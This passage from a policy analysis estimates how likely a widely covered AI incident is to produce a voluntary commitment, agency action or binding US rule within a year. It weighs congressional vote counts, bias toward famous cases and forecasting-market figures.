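The election improved the odds, but Republican votes are still needed. The morning after, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

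Time is also short. A commenter on Soares's post noted that policy campaigners normally expect a major reform to take six to ten years. An incident late in a legislative session can also leave too little time to act. According to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone by 16 September.

The estimate is most sensitive to enactment. With the other two inputs at their middle values, moving enactment from low to high raises the estimate from 4 to 25 percent. The same move raises it from 10 to 20 percent for coverage, and from about 11 to 18 percent for an undecided government. People who want a rule may therefore gain more from drafting a bill and finding Republican votes for it than from getting more publicity.

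The calculation leaves out rules adopted when sustained coverage or an undecided government is missing. California passed its law on frontier developers without a comparable shock, and Congress could do the same. If Congress or an agency had a 5 percent chance of adopting a rule when either condition was missing, the middle estimate would rise from about 15 to 18 percent. These figures give the chance that a rule follows an incident, which is higher than the chance that the incident causes it, because some of those rules would have come anyway.

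### Easier outcomes

Weaker responses need fewer steps. A single member of Congress can introduce a bill without a month of coverage or an undecided government, so the estimate for a bill is a single judgement. A voluntary commitment needs sustained coverage, but even a government that has firmly rejected regulation may want one as a substitute for a law. An agency can act without Congress if one of its existing powers fits.

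| Outcome within twelve months | Middle calculation | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill introduced in response | One judgement | 75% | 90% | 98% |
| New voluntary commitment | 0.60 × 0.70 | 20% | 42% | 72% |
| Existing power used against a developer | 0.60 × 0.50 | 12% | 30% | 56% |
| New binding national rule | 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.35 | 2% | 15% | 41% |

The low figure for a bill allows for incidents like the espionage campaign, which led to a hearing but no prominent bill on developers' duties. The middle figure is based on the two bills that appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and the high figure is for incidents in which people have died.

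If coverage is sustained, the low, middle and high estimates for the chance of a voluntary commitment are 50, 70 and 90 percent. The White House obtained such a commitment ten weeks after the July breach, which supports the middle estimate. The chance could be lower because companies that have already signed may feel no need to promise more, or higher because a worse incident would give them a strong reason to head off a law.

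For existing powers, the corresponding low, middle and high values are 30, 50 and 70 percent. The Federal Trade Commission's response to the July breach supports the low value, because by early December the agency had only demanded documents and testimony. The Commerce Department's action in June supports the high value, and the middle value is the midpoint.

### The bias from famous cases

Studying only famous cases makes shocks look more powerful than they are. Suppose that 100 shocking incidents occur and ten of them each lead to a law. People later remember all ten, because the laws made them famous, but only ten of the other 90. Anyone who studied just the 20 remembered cases would conclude that half of all shocks produce a law, when the true figure is one in ten.

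This is why Livingston's count of ignored emergencies and Eisensee and Strömberg's analysis of thousands of disasters are so valuable. Few comparable records exist for AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, but Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that it depends on press reports and therefore contains too many high-profile cases and too few minor ones. For self-driving cars, they could compare it with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing the vehicles, but most other kinds of AI failure have no such benchmark.

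Companies also keep some failures to themselves. CNAS quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that companies face more pressure to disclose an incident when it harms an outsider. The public record therefore underrepresents near misses that stayed inside a company, which are the least likely to change policy.

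The estimate reduces this bias by starting from incidents that are already widely covered, so it doesn't apply to AI incidents in general, which are much less likely to lead to a new rule. The coverage input may still be too high, since most of the cases behind it are remembered because the coverage lasted. Counting the July breach as a failure now would be the opposite error, because the twelve months after it run until July 2027.

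### What forecasters expected

Forecasts offer a rough check, although none covers what would happen after an incident. A RAND Forecasting Initiative question on whether the U.S. federal government would enact legislation substantively regulating artificial intelligence before 2026 ended with a crowd forecast of 1 percent, and no such law passed. To count, a law had to impose binding duties specific to AI. Executive orders and research funding were excluded.

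Other forecasters thought action more likely in 2026. In January, the chance of a new safety requirement on private companies that year was 37 percent on a tiny play-money market, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. In mid-May, Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* stood at 28 percent, with less than $100,000 traded. Less than four weeks of the year remain, and either outcome seems unlikely, since the June order on AI testing was voluntary. That wouldn't prove the forecasts were bad, because both put the chance well below half.

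The most useful comparison is a forecast over a longer period. In a question listed on Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI moratorium provision* (2025), forecasters gave a 35 percent chance that the United States would require safety checks for AI models, by law, regulation or executive order, before 20 January 2029. This works out to roughly 12 percent a year if spread evenly over about three and a half years. The middle estimate of 15 percent is close, but the forecast also counted executive orders and was made before Mythos, the July breach and the Democratic victory, all of which probably raised the chance.

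Hashim is much more optimistic. According to Newsroom America, he predicted after the midterms that Congress would pass a bill on frontier models in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might even sign it. If he is right, the middle estimate is too low for the coming year. But the election would also have contributed a good deal to a law passed that soon, so the law would be weak evidence that warning shots alone can change policy.
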